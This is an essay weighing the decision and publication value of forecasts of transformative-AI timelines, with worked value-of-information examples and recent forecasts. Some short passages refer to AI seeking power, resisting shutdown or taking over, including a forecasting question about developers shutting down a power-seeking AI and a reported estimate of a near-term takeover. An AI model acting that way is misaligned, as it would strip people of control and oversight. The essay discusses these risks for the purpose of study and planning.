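# The instrumental versus direct value of forecasting timelines to transformative AI

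## What AI timeline forecasts are and how they could reduce risk

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Academics, policy institutes, forecasting platforms and small research groups publish these forecasts. Most concern AI well beyond today's, and the broadest target is transformative AI, which means AI capable enough to change civilisation on the scale of an industrial revolution. Forecasters define that target more precisely in different ways, and a common choice is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at most or all cognitive work.

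People forecast AI timelines partly out of curiosity, but many forecasters also think that transformative AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people lose control of it or because a few people use it to take control of everyone else. They hope that a forecast will make such a catastrophe less likely. It might help someone make a better decision or, once public, change what many people believe and do.

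### A threshold and a spread of dates

A usable forecast has a threshold and a probability distribution over when AI might cross it. Strictly, "AI timeline" means that distribution, but people often reduce it to a single year in conversation.

A forecast year means little without a threshold for what counts as AGI. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual State of AI Report with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone could grade that prediction, Lee (2026) contrasts it with LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. People could still disagree about which experts count, but the definition would limit the disagreement.

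The choice of threshold can move the forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. Framing the same definition differently can shift answers by another ten to fifteen years.

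Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until developers build a system with some capability, the time until that system affects the physical world, and the time until a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. People trying to prevent a catastrophe most need to know when the point of no return will come. Most published forecasts are about capabilities instead, so planners have to guess the gap between the capability date and the point of no return.

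### How to read a distribution

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes some of the most closely watched timelines. In its August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, three members each gave a probability distribution for when the "Automated Coder" would arrive (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The term means an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Eli Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

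Lifland's median was January 2030, meaning he thought arrival before that date as likely as arrival after it. His 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, leaving a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one. The mode, or most likely year, almost certainly falls before the median. The 31 months between June 2027 and January 2030 contain 40% of the probability, or about 15% a year, while the next 40% is spread over nearly 41 years, at about 1% a year.

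Timelines tend to have this shape because AI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive arbitrarily late. A member of the AI Futures Project gave a reader two further reasons: uncertainty spreads over more years in the late tail, and computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly the further ahead one projects. If the Automated Coder does not arrive in the next few years, it could therefore arrive much later.

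Comparing medians alone can therefore hide most of a disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, gave January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030 as his 10%, 50% and 90% dates. Their medians were 26 months apart and their 10% dates only five months apart, but their 90% dates differed by forty years. They nearly agreed on how seriously to take a very early arrival, so their main disagreement was over how much to prepare for a late one.

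Mixing up the median and the mode has already caused public confusion. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI's next few years might go, placing the decisive events in 2027 because that was their most likely year. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. When the group published a new model some months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's central output and reported a long delay. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that these were different statistics. The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped to the end of 2030, but they overstated how far.

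Forecasts can also be conditional. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group has, since August 2026, forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government that halted development would not prove such a forecast wrong, so a reader who expects a halt has to add the delay to the forecast.

### How forecasters arrive at their dates

Expert surveys are the oldest widely used method. Katja Grace and colleagues got the 2047 and 2116 forecasts by surveying thousands of AI researchers. Crowd forecasts combine estimates from volunteers on platforms such as Metaculus, or from traders in prediction markets.

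In a compute-based model, the modeller estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI with a given ability, then projects when a developer will have enough, allowing for software that makes better use of each chip. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is one example. It covers the path from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

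Trend extrapolation needs less theory. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures each new model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Forecasters then extrapolate the trend in time horizons. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called this trend the best single piece of evidence on when coding would be automated, despite its flaws.

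By August the group preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. Lifland and colleagues list Kokotajlo's estimates that uplift is 2 in August 2026, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift is 20 at the Automated Coder threshold. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so AI would reach the threshold in May 2028. If the doubling time were four months, it would do so in January 2028.

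Scenario writers use a different method. *AI 2027* was written one period at a time, from the first few months to an ending, then discarded and started over. A scenario shows how events might fit together, but a single story doesn't show how likely they are, so its writers have to supply probabilities separately.

Most published dates also rely on a good deal of judgement. Brendan Halstead's version of the group's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland lengthened his own timeline because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes.

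### Where forecasts stand at the end of 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

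Their main evidence came from METR, which had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues converted into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive of their model distributions. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median arrival date was February 2027.

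Others accept much of this evidence but draw slightly weaker conclusions from it. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if there were nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months.

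In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) is less comfortable with METR's findings, which he had at first largely endorsed. He points out that METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, while people with long timelines usually expect the obstacle to come later, for example in collecting data from fields outside AI research. That objection affects forecasts only for what comes after the Superhuman AI Researcher. His other main doubt, which applies to both milestones, is that Anthropic very likely gave its more productive researchers extra computing power for experiments, which could explain a good part of the acceleration that METR and others attribute to AI.

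Larger groups of forecasters give much later dates. Lee reports a median of 2050 from the LEAP panel, which answered in April and May 2026. Sarma and colleagues, writing early that year, found that prediction markets and compute-based models centred on the 2030s, well before the researchers' 2047. Different definitions do not explain why LEAP's date is later than the AI Futures Project's. LEAP's definition of AGI includes a cost limit, but it only requires the ability to do 90% of non-physical work, while the AI Futures Project's requires virtually all tasks. Timing may explain some of the gap, since all these figures predate METR's report. Forecasters may also tend to be cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had underestimated the pace of progress over the previous eighteen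 months. The rest of the gap looks like real disagreement, and Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Two routes from a forecast to lower risk

There were two good reasons to start studying AGI timelines, each corresponding to a way a forecast might reduce the risk of catastrophe. One was to reduce uncertainty so that people could make better decisions. The other was to build credible evidence that would persuade sceptics to take AGI seriously.

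A forecast has informing value when it leads someone to choose a better action than they otherwise would have. For example, a foundation might be deciding whether to train new safety researchers, who will need five years to become useful, or to give more money to the researchers it already supports. A credible forecast that transformative AI will arrive soon could persuade it to fund the existing researchers. If the foundation disbelieves the forecast, or would have funded the existing researchers anyway, the forecast has no informing value, however accurate it is.

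Publication value is how much making a forecast public reduces risk through attention, urgency or coordination, whether or not the forecast improves any planner's choice. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped for something similar. They described their goal as predictive accuracy, but they also wanted to "spark a broad conversation" about where AI is heading and how to steer it.

People sometimes call the first kind of value instrumental and the second direct, but both words can mislead. Philosophers contrast instrumental value with intrinsic value, and nobody in this debate claims that forecasts are valuable in themselves. "Direct" isn't literally accurate either, because a forecast lowers risk only if somebody acts differently in response. The word can only refer here to an effect of publishing the forecast.

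The two differ in whether the benefit would remain if only one planner saw the forecast. The foundation's benefit would, since it could make the same choice after reading a confidential memo. But if legislators hold hearings because a forecast has been widely covered in newspapers and their voters are asking about it, the benefit depends on the public knowing about the forecast.

A forecast can be widely read and still have only informing value. A thousand foundations might read the same published forecast and each improve its own grants. These gains are informing value because each foundation would still have benefited if the other 999 had missed the forecast. In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues credit forecasts with two kinds of value, a predictive signal that can guide near-term action and a process that clarifies the options for longer-term preparation. Both count as informing value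 because a single planner could benefit from them.

One document often offers both routes. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and they warned that China could probably steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher. The head of one AI company could respond to that warning by tightening the company's security the same week, without waiting for other companies. No single reader could bring about an industry-wide pause, and each company has reason not to pause until it knows that its rivals have seen and believe the same forecast.

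## The view that forecasts help by informing decisions

The usual defence of timeline forecasting is that people face choices whose merits depend on when transformative AI arrives. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for the field, describes better decisions as the ultimate goal of forecasting. On this view, a forecast needs to reach only the people who will act on it.

Some of the best arguments for this view came in reply to a critic. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that people worried about AI already know enough to act. Several readers replied with examples of decisions that they thought nobody could make well without some idea of when transformative AI will arrive. A commenter writing as tlevin gave the fullest list, and cared less about when AI will reach a given ability than about when people will make the most important decisions about building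 it.

### Four choices that turn on the date

An alignment researcher, someone who works on making AI systems do what people intend, could run experiments on today's types of model or develop theory that should apply to any advanced AI. McAleese (2022) argued in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to be relevant if timelines are short. If transformative AI arrives in two years, developers will probably build it much as they build models now, so a technique for detecting deception in a current model has a good chance of carrying over. If it arrives in 25 years, they may be using an architecture not yet invented. McAleese warns that researchers' experiments may matter less if they pick the wrong architecture, though some alignment research does not depend on the architecture.

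The argument is sound, but the date is only a proxy. The researcher needs to know whether the most important models will resemble today's, which is how tlevin puts the question. They very likely will if the date is early, and they still might if it is late, because current methods could last for decades. The researcher's own talents matter too. A mathematician who is much better at proofs than at experiments might stay with theory under any plausible forecast.

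Policymakers care about the date because officials change on a known schedule. The current US presidential term ends in January 2029. Suppose an adviser must decide whose support to seek for a plan to oversee advanced AI. If the crucial decisions come before then, the adviser should write the plan for the people now in office. If they come later, it would be better to build support in both parties and take longer over the details. Another reader who replied to Elmore applied the same reasoning to people who specialise in influencing one party. The more likely transformative AI is by January 2029, the stronger the case for specialising in Republicans, since Democrats have roughly an even chance of holding the presidency after that.

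A forecast that moves across the fixed end date of a presidential term can overturn a plan. In August 2026 Eli Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, a year into the next term. By November he and his colleagues expected the more capable Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. An adviser who trusted these forecasts would have had good reason to stop preparing for the next administration and start lobbying the current one. A shift of the same length between two dates in the 2040s would hardly affect anyone's plans today.

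David Manheim, also replying to Elmore, objected that the difference between five and seven years doesn't matter for policy. He argued that a society facing 90% unemployment or an existential threat needs the same policies either way, although he granted that the politics would differ. His example favours his case because five and seven years from April 2025 are 2030 and 2032, which fall in the same presidential term. Three and five years would have been 2028 and 2030, under two different administrations. He may well be right that the adviser should ask for the same law in both cases, but the adviser still has to decide which administration to ask.

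The date transformative AI arrives also affects which political projects have time to work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of supporting candidates for state or junior national offices, which is more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 because the candidates can use those offices to reach higher ones. Detailed plans that rely on existing safety techniques look most valuable if AI arrives soon.

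A funder has to decide how fast to spend. Money held back can grow, but it can't help prevent a catastrophe that happens before it is spent. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models this trade-off with a philanthropist who decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. If the world has done enough research by the time AGI emerges, the philanthropist can spend the leftover money on whatever good things then exist. If it hasn't, humanity goes extinct. The arrival date determines how many rounds of spending happen before AGI emerges. A more detailed model, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, lets funders enter their own timelines and calculates a spending schedule.

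To use a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, a funder also needs a view about when money does the most good. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal conversation about early-stage research, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10- to 100-fold. They would wait to spend most of the money until the intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* rejects this plan on the grounds that by then either humanity will already have lost or funding will be abundant. Two funders who accept the same early forecast could therefore disagree about whether to spend now or save.

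Some evidence suggests that shorter timelines have changed what a large funder does. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the first reason for speeding up its AI grants is that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff explain that as their timelines shortened, they put more effort into strategy and headhunting to fill gaps for which they had received no good applications. They had to close an open call for proposals to free up the time. They expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants from their main partner in 2026.

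It is harder to say how much credit forecasters deserve. In Coefficient Giving's announcement, the writer had also shortened their own timelines, largely because AI capabilities were progressing rapidly, AI agents were writing software and AI companies' revenue was growing. Anyone could see those developments without reading a forecast. If the funder would have sped up after seeing them anyway, published timelines did little to inform its decision, even though beliefs about when transformative AI would arrive mattered a great deal.

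Someone planning a career may have to choose between acting now and training first. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) considers a person who could start work in January 2027 or begin a two-year master's degree in public policy then. The degree would make the person 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036. If the person treats the end of 2033, a median forecast, as a deadline, starting work immediately gives seven years of work. Taking the degree leaves five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is also worth seven, so the options tie.

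The tie disappears when the student uses a whole distribution. tlevin borrows rough estimates from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of when the decisions that matter most will be made. In these estimates, 15% of the total importance falls before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. The student would miss the 15% but gain 40% of the 45%, which is 18%, so getting the degree is slightly better.

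tlevin then adjusts for leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a particular date. If effort counts three times as much before 2029 as in the following eight years, and a third as much after 2036, the shares become 44%, 43% and 13%. The student now misses 44% and gains only 17%, and should start work at once. tlevin says that these multipliers may be totally wrong, but the example shows how a change in the forecast could reverse the decision. Without the leverage adjustment, and with the 2029–2036 share held at 45%, the degree stops being worthwhile once the share before 2029 passes 18%.

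That sensitivity depends on the degree's benefit being modest. Benjamin Todd, who also replied to Elmore, estimated that building skills, organisations or a movement can increase a person's leverage about tenfold. Someone with an option that good should take it under almost any forecast that leaves a reasonable chance of transformative AI arriving later. Elmore accepted that career planning is one of the better reasons to think about timelines, but she objected mainly to using them to choose between interventions.

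### How much a forecast is worth

Decision analysts have an exact way to measure this benefit. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) credits Howard Raiffa's work of 1968 for the idea of value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker does by choosing after an uncertainty resolves instead of before. For a forecast, it is the expected value of the best action chosen after seeing the forecast, minus the value of the best action chosen now:

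VOI = E( max E(V | s) ) − max E(V)

Here V is the value of an action, s is the signal (the forecast), E is an average weighted by probability, and "max" means choosing the best available action. The planner chooses an action for each possible signal in the first term, but must choose one action for all cases in the second.

An invented example shows how the formula works. A planner thinks there is a 40% chance that transformative AI will arrive early and a 60% chance that it will arrive late, and can fund only one of two safety programmes. The table shows how many percentage points each programme would take off the risk of catastrophe.

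| Programme | Early arrival (40%) | Late arrival (60%) | Expected cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Slow | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Without a forecast, the planner should choose the slow programme, which is better by a tenth of a point but has a 40% chance of achieving nothing.

Now suppose the planner could learn the truth before choosing. The planner would choose the fast programme in the early case, cutting risk by 2 points, and the slow programme in the late case, cutting it by 2.5. The average reduction is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.5, or 2.3 points. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 0.8 points to this planner, and no forecast of the date can be worth more.

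Real forecasts are sometimes wrong. Suppose a forecaster will predict either "early" or "late", and is right 70% of the time whichever is true. The planner will hear "early" with probability 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 46%. The planner should then raise the probability of early arrival from 40% to 61% and switch to the fast programme, which is worth 1.61 points at that probability, compared with 0.98 for the slow one. If the prediction is "late", the planner should lower the probability of early arrival to 22% and stay with the slow programme, which is then worth 1.94 points. The average over the two predictions is 1.79 points. The forecast therefore adds 0.29 points, a little over a third of the value of perfect foresight, and all of that gain comes from the cases when the forecaster predicts "early" and the planner switches.

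If the forecaster is right a fraction *a* of the time, a planner who always follows the forecast can expect to cut risk by 0.6 + 1.7*a* points. That beats the 1.5 points available without a forecast only if *a* is above about 53%. Below that level, the planner should choose the slow programme even after hearing "early", so the forecast is worth nothing. A forecaster who is right 52% of the time does slightly better than a coin toss and so gives some evidence about the date, but not enough to change what the planner does.

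A forecast therefore has informing value only if at least one of its possible results would change somebody's choice. Whether it would depends on the planner as well as the forecast. The fast programme becomes the better choice when the probability of early arrival passes 43%, and a planner who starts at 40% is already close to that. If a planner with the same two programmes starts at 10% and hears "early" from the 70% forecaster, they should raise the probability only to 21% and still choose the slow programme. The forecast is worth nothing to this second planner, although it was worth 0.29 points to the first.

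The value of a forecast depends just as much on the available alternatives. If the first planner could also choose a third programme that cuts risk by 1.9 points whenever AI arrives, that programme would be the best choice without a forecast. It is a timeline-robust action, meaning the best choice or close to it across the plausible range of dates. The planner should keep it after hearing "early" and switch to the slow programme after hearing "late", but switching gains only 0.04 points. The value of the 70% forecast therefore falls from 0.29 points to about 0.02. People who think that forecasts are valuable for decisions need to believe that good robust options are scarce, or at least noticeably worse than the best plan for a known date.

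The example favours forecasting by assuming that the planner knows how accurate the forecaster is and can still switch programmes when the forecast arrives. Many real planners have signed contracts or hired staff by then. But the example also understates the value of public forecasts by counting only one decision. If thousands of people have to make choices like the ones above, a public forecast can be worth a lot in total even if it changes the plans of only a few of them.

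### Which questions are worth forecasting

Forecasters have usually put more effort into accuracy than into choosing what to forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to correct this by looking for highly informative questions about AI. They began with an outcome they cared about, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined this as fewer than 5,000 people being alive at some point before then, with AI as a proximate cause. They then looked for earlier events that would change people's estimates of how likely that outcome is.

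The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts, mostly in AI risk or machine learning, and three were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-term questions. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would shift that estimate a lot. A "conditional tree" is a diagram showing these events and how the estimate changes along each branch. They turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

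Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of extinction, spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these and other judgements to choose a shortlist, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI answered random parts of the shortlist. For comparison, the researchers added ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Only the superforecasters rated these ten in full.

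The researchers scored each question by how much its answer should change a person's beliefs. Write U for extinction and c for the event in the question. The score is

( P(c) × KL(U given c) + P(not c) × KL(U given not c) ) ÷ H(U)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probability of extinction is from the old one. H(U) is the person's initial uncertainty about extinction. The result is the share of that uncertainty the person expects the answer to remove. An event that would greatly change someone's view but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score.

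| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the response does not reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their assets | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, there is no aligned AGI | 0.37% | 14.71% |
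| Before 2040, machines reach parity with human intelligence | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the final comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones in the superforecasters' ratings. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not significant.

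The comparison favours the interview questions, because the researchers chose most of them for seeming informative and chose the platform questions for being popular. The samples were also tiny. Much of the 3.55% score in the table comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That scenario therefore accounted for half of the extinction risk this person saw. The study is reasonable evidence that popularity is a poor guide to how informative a question is, but it can't reliably rank individual questions.

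It was also laborious. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that included members of the same institute, tested whether AI could write such questions instead. The researchers gave eight language models recent news about 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they asked the models for a smaller one that should bear on it and resolve within a particular 30-day window. They then measured how far the market price of the larger question moved when the answer to the smaller one became public. More capable models did better, but even the top three, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored only slightly above a random-timing baseline. Developers have released stronger models since.

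The question in the last row of the table is the closest to a timeline forecast. Experts, who on average put the probability of extinction at 17%, expected to learn a fair amount about that risk from the answer, while superforecasters, who put it at 0.25%, expected to learn almost nothing. Only four experts answered, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. If the gap is real, people who already worry about AI would learn more about the danger from an arrival date than sceptics would.

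Even a precise version of this result would not show how much a timeline forecast is worth to a planner. McCaslin and colleagues use "value of information" to mean an expected change in belief, while the formula for the two programmes measures an improvement in choice, and a forecast can change beliefs without improving choices. If the outcome of interest is whether arrival is early or late, the forecaster who is right 70% of the time removes about 12% of the uncertainty for the planner who starts at 40%, and about 9% for the one who starts at 10%. Although these reductions are similar, only the first planner has any reason to act differently.

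A question can also score low and still inform a decision. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same whether AI arrives early or late, which is roughly what the superforecasters' answers imply. Learning the date would then not change their estimate of that risk, so a question about the date would score zero. A planner could still use the answer to decide whether to fund the fast programme or the slow one. A low score for timeline questions is therefore weak evidence against forecasting the date. To measure informing value directly, researchers would have to ask planners what they would do after each possible answer, and how much better that would be than what they are doing now. McCaslin and colleagues plan for part of this. They treat writing questions as the start of a cycle in which forecasters then estimate how much particular policies would reduce the risk, and policymakers say whether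 the results are useful to them.

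## The view that the right actions barely depend on the date

Some critics of timeline forecasting argue that a forecast could rarely change what a planner does, because the most useful work on AI risk is useful whenever transformative AI arrives. They can accept that an early arrival would be much more dangerous than a late one and still recommend the same work.

### Brundage's reasons

Miles Brundage's *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) makes this case in detail. Brundage was working at OpenAI and had spent about ten years in AI policy. He valued timeline research highly compared with a random research topic, but suspected that many people expected too much from it. He gave six reasons. The last, which he called the weakest, was that people who seem to be speculating risk their reputations.

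Brundage first argued that timeline research had already delivered much of its value. When few people took AGI seriously, a good survey showing that AI researchers thought it plausible this century could change minds. By 2022 there were credible surveys, government reports that mentioned AGI without dismissing it, and a book by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook. More research could narrow the estimates and reconcile conflicting answers, but Brundage expected that to be less valuable.

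He also doubted that stronger evidence would convince people who were still unconvinced, since they had already rejected plenty of similar evidence. This didn't worry him much, because policymakers can act without complete consensus. Coefficient Giving's announcement of faster AI grants fits his view fairly well, since progress in AI itself had largely persuaded its writer.

Brundage also argued from experience. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images, because they knew what OpenAI and others were working on. He recalls this didn't help them prepare very much. Someone still had to examine each system when it appeared, including for risks nobody could have anticipated, coordinate with other organisations, and alert people who had ignored the earlier predictions. He thought better forecasts would have made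 only some of this go more smoothly, and he expected AGI to be similar.

This is one person's recollection, and it leaves out a decision that forecasts may have informed. Brundage stresses that people have to be "in the room" to have an effect, but they have to decide to get there some time beforehand. He says he first got involved in AI partly because he was intrigued by how widely people's timelines varied.

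For planners, Brundage's most important reason is his view that most of the necessary actions barely depend on the date. He agreed that plans should differ between AGI in one year and AGI in a hundred. But across a more reasonable range, he thought people should do much the same things: assess the risks of AI systems more rigorously, get AI developers to share what they learn about safety, place competent and well-intentioned people in companies and governments, start serious regulation, and do basic safety and policy research. He also thought people could raise the alarm without an AGI date, because existing AI was already worrying enough.

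An action may be worthwhile no matter when transformative AI arrives, but whether it is the best use of the next dollar may still depend on the date. A funder with a fixed budget could support everything on Brundage's list and still need a forecast to decide how much to spend on each item. The list is also controversial. One reader, who thought even less of timeline research than Brundage did, suspected that regulation could be a bad idea and guessed that most efforts to place well-meaning people in important AI companies had done more harm than good. These objections undermine Brundage's list, but a better forecast of the date wouldn't settle them, which supports his doubts about forecasting.

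Brundage also said he would change his mind if he saw several historical cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of timeline research, in ways that the evidence available by 2022 did not already justify. Realistic examples of different dates, within a reasonable range, leading to substantially different policies would also persuade him, as would examples of timeline research leading naturally to other valuable work.

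Examples of policies that differ with the timeline should now be easier to find. Brundage's example of a reasonable view was that AGI would probably arrive this century but probably not in the next few years. Prominent forecasts now range from about one year, for the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher, to more than twenty years, for AGI as LEAP defines it. These forecasts are much closer than before to the extremes at which Brundage agreed that plans should differ.

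### How a robust programme can make a forecast worthless

The formula for value of information shows when Brundage's argument works. In this example, the planner choosing between a fast programme and a slow one has a third option, a robust programme that does well whenever AI arrives. The table gives the reduction in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points.

| Programme | Early arrival (40%) | Late arrival (60%) | Expected cut |
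|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Slow | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Robust | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.08 |

The robust programme is easily the best choice for a planner who doesn't know when AI will arrive, although the fast programme beats it by 0.1 points if AI arrives early and the slow one beats it by 0.3 if AI arrives late. A planner with perfect foresight would therefore never choose it, and could still expect to cut risk by 2.3 points. But adding the robust programme as an option reduces the advantage of perfect foresight over choosing without a forecast from 0.8 points to only 0.22.

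With the robust programme available, a forecast that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because the planner should fund that programme whatever the forecaster says. If the forecaster says "early", the planner should raise the probability of early arrival from 40% to 61%, which makes the robust programme worth 2.02 points and the fast one 1.61. If the forecaster says "late", the probability falls to 22%, and the robust programme is worth 2.13 points and the slow one 1.94. The same forecast was worth 0.29 points when the robust programme didn't exist.

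Only a very good forecaster could change this planner's choice. The robust programme is best when the probability of early arrival is between about 14% and 92%. A prediction of "late" can lower the probability below 14% only if the forecaster is right more than 81% of the time. Even a forecaster who is right 90% of the time adds only 0.09 points, compared with 0.63 in the original example.

However, critics of forecasting need to show that their preferred actions are good as well as robust. Suppose that the robust programme cut risk by 1.2 points whenever AI arrived. The planner should never fund it, because either the fast or the slow programme would always be better, and the forecast would still be worth 0.29 points.

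Planners can sometimes create a robust option by dividing their money. Suppose there is no third programme, but each programme's effect grows with the square root of its share of the budget, so half the money buys about 71% of the effect. Without a forecast, the planner should give 47% of the money to the fast programme and the rest to the slow one, which cuts risk by 2.05 points. The planner should raise the fast programme's share to 73% if the 70% forecaster says "early" and lower it to 28% if the forecaster says "late".

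These are large changes in spending, but together they make the forecast worth only about 0.05 points, because a moderately wrong split does nearly as well as the right one. So a funder could move a lot of money in response to a forecast without reducing risk by much. This also makes Brundage's request for historical cases hard to satisfy. A case where a funder changed plans would show that a forecast had influence, but someone would still have to estimate how much better the new plans were.

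### Plans that survive a new forecast

Elmore leads PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models until it is safe to continue. She accepts that a careful timeline estimate can be useful, but thinks most updates to it should not affect a good plan. She argues that if every new forecast overturns a plan, the plan is probably too fragile to pursue, and its maker should have allowed for more powerful AI from the start.

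She also worries about what people lose by changing course. She has seen people abandon projects that might have worked, but might not have reached their full effect until 2029, to spend months looking for something faster. She says that what they find is usually worse, because otherwise they would already have been doing it. Some people around PauseAI thought that protests and local organising took too long and that the group should try to go viral on social media instead. Elmore replied that protests have an effect even before they become large, partly by attracting attention on social media.

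These people are treating a median as a deadline, as the student did in tlevin's first calculation. They also overlook what a project achieves before that date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to come in time. He guesses that when someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to have an impact, it remains the best about half the time after considering them.

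The right action barely depends on the date because a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. If a slow project would be twice as good as an immediate one when it finishes in time, it remains the better choice unless the chance of AI arriving first is above 50%. If it would be three times as good, the chance would have to be above 67%. On the other side, Ord argues that immediate work is more valuable because AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

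Elmore's advice works well for small updates, but the update in November 2026 was large. Lifland and colleagues estimated a 35–65% chance that AI surpasses top human experts before 2028. On that estimate, a book that takes five years would keep between 35% and 65% of its value, and less after allowing for arrivals between 2028 and the end of 2031. A book twice as good as the alternative could easily stop being the best choice. Another reader strongly agreed with Elmore that people talk too much about timelines, but still thought it mattered whether AI was two, five or twenty years away.

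### Alignment research and the 18-month test

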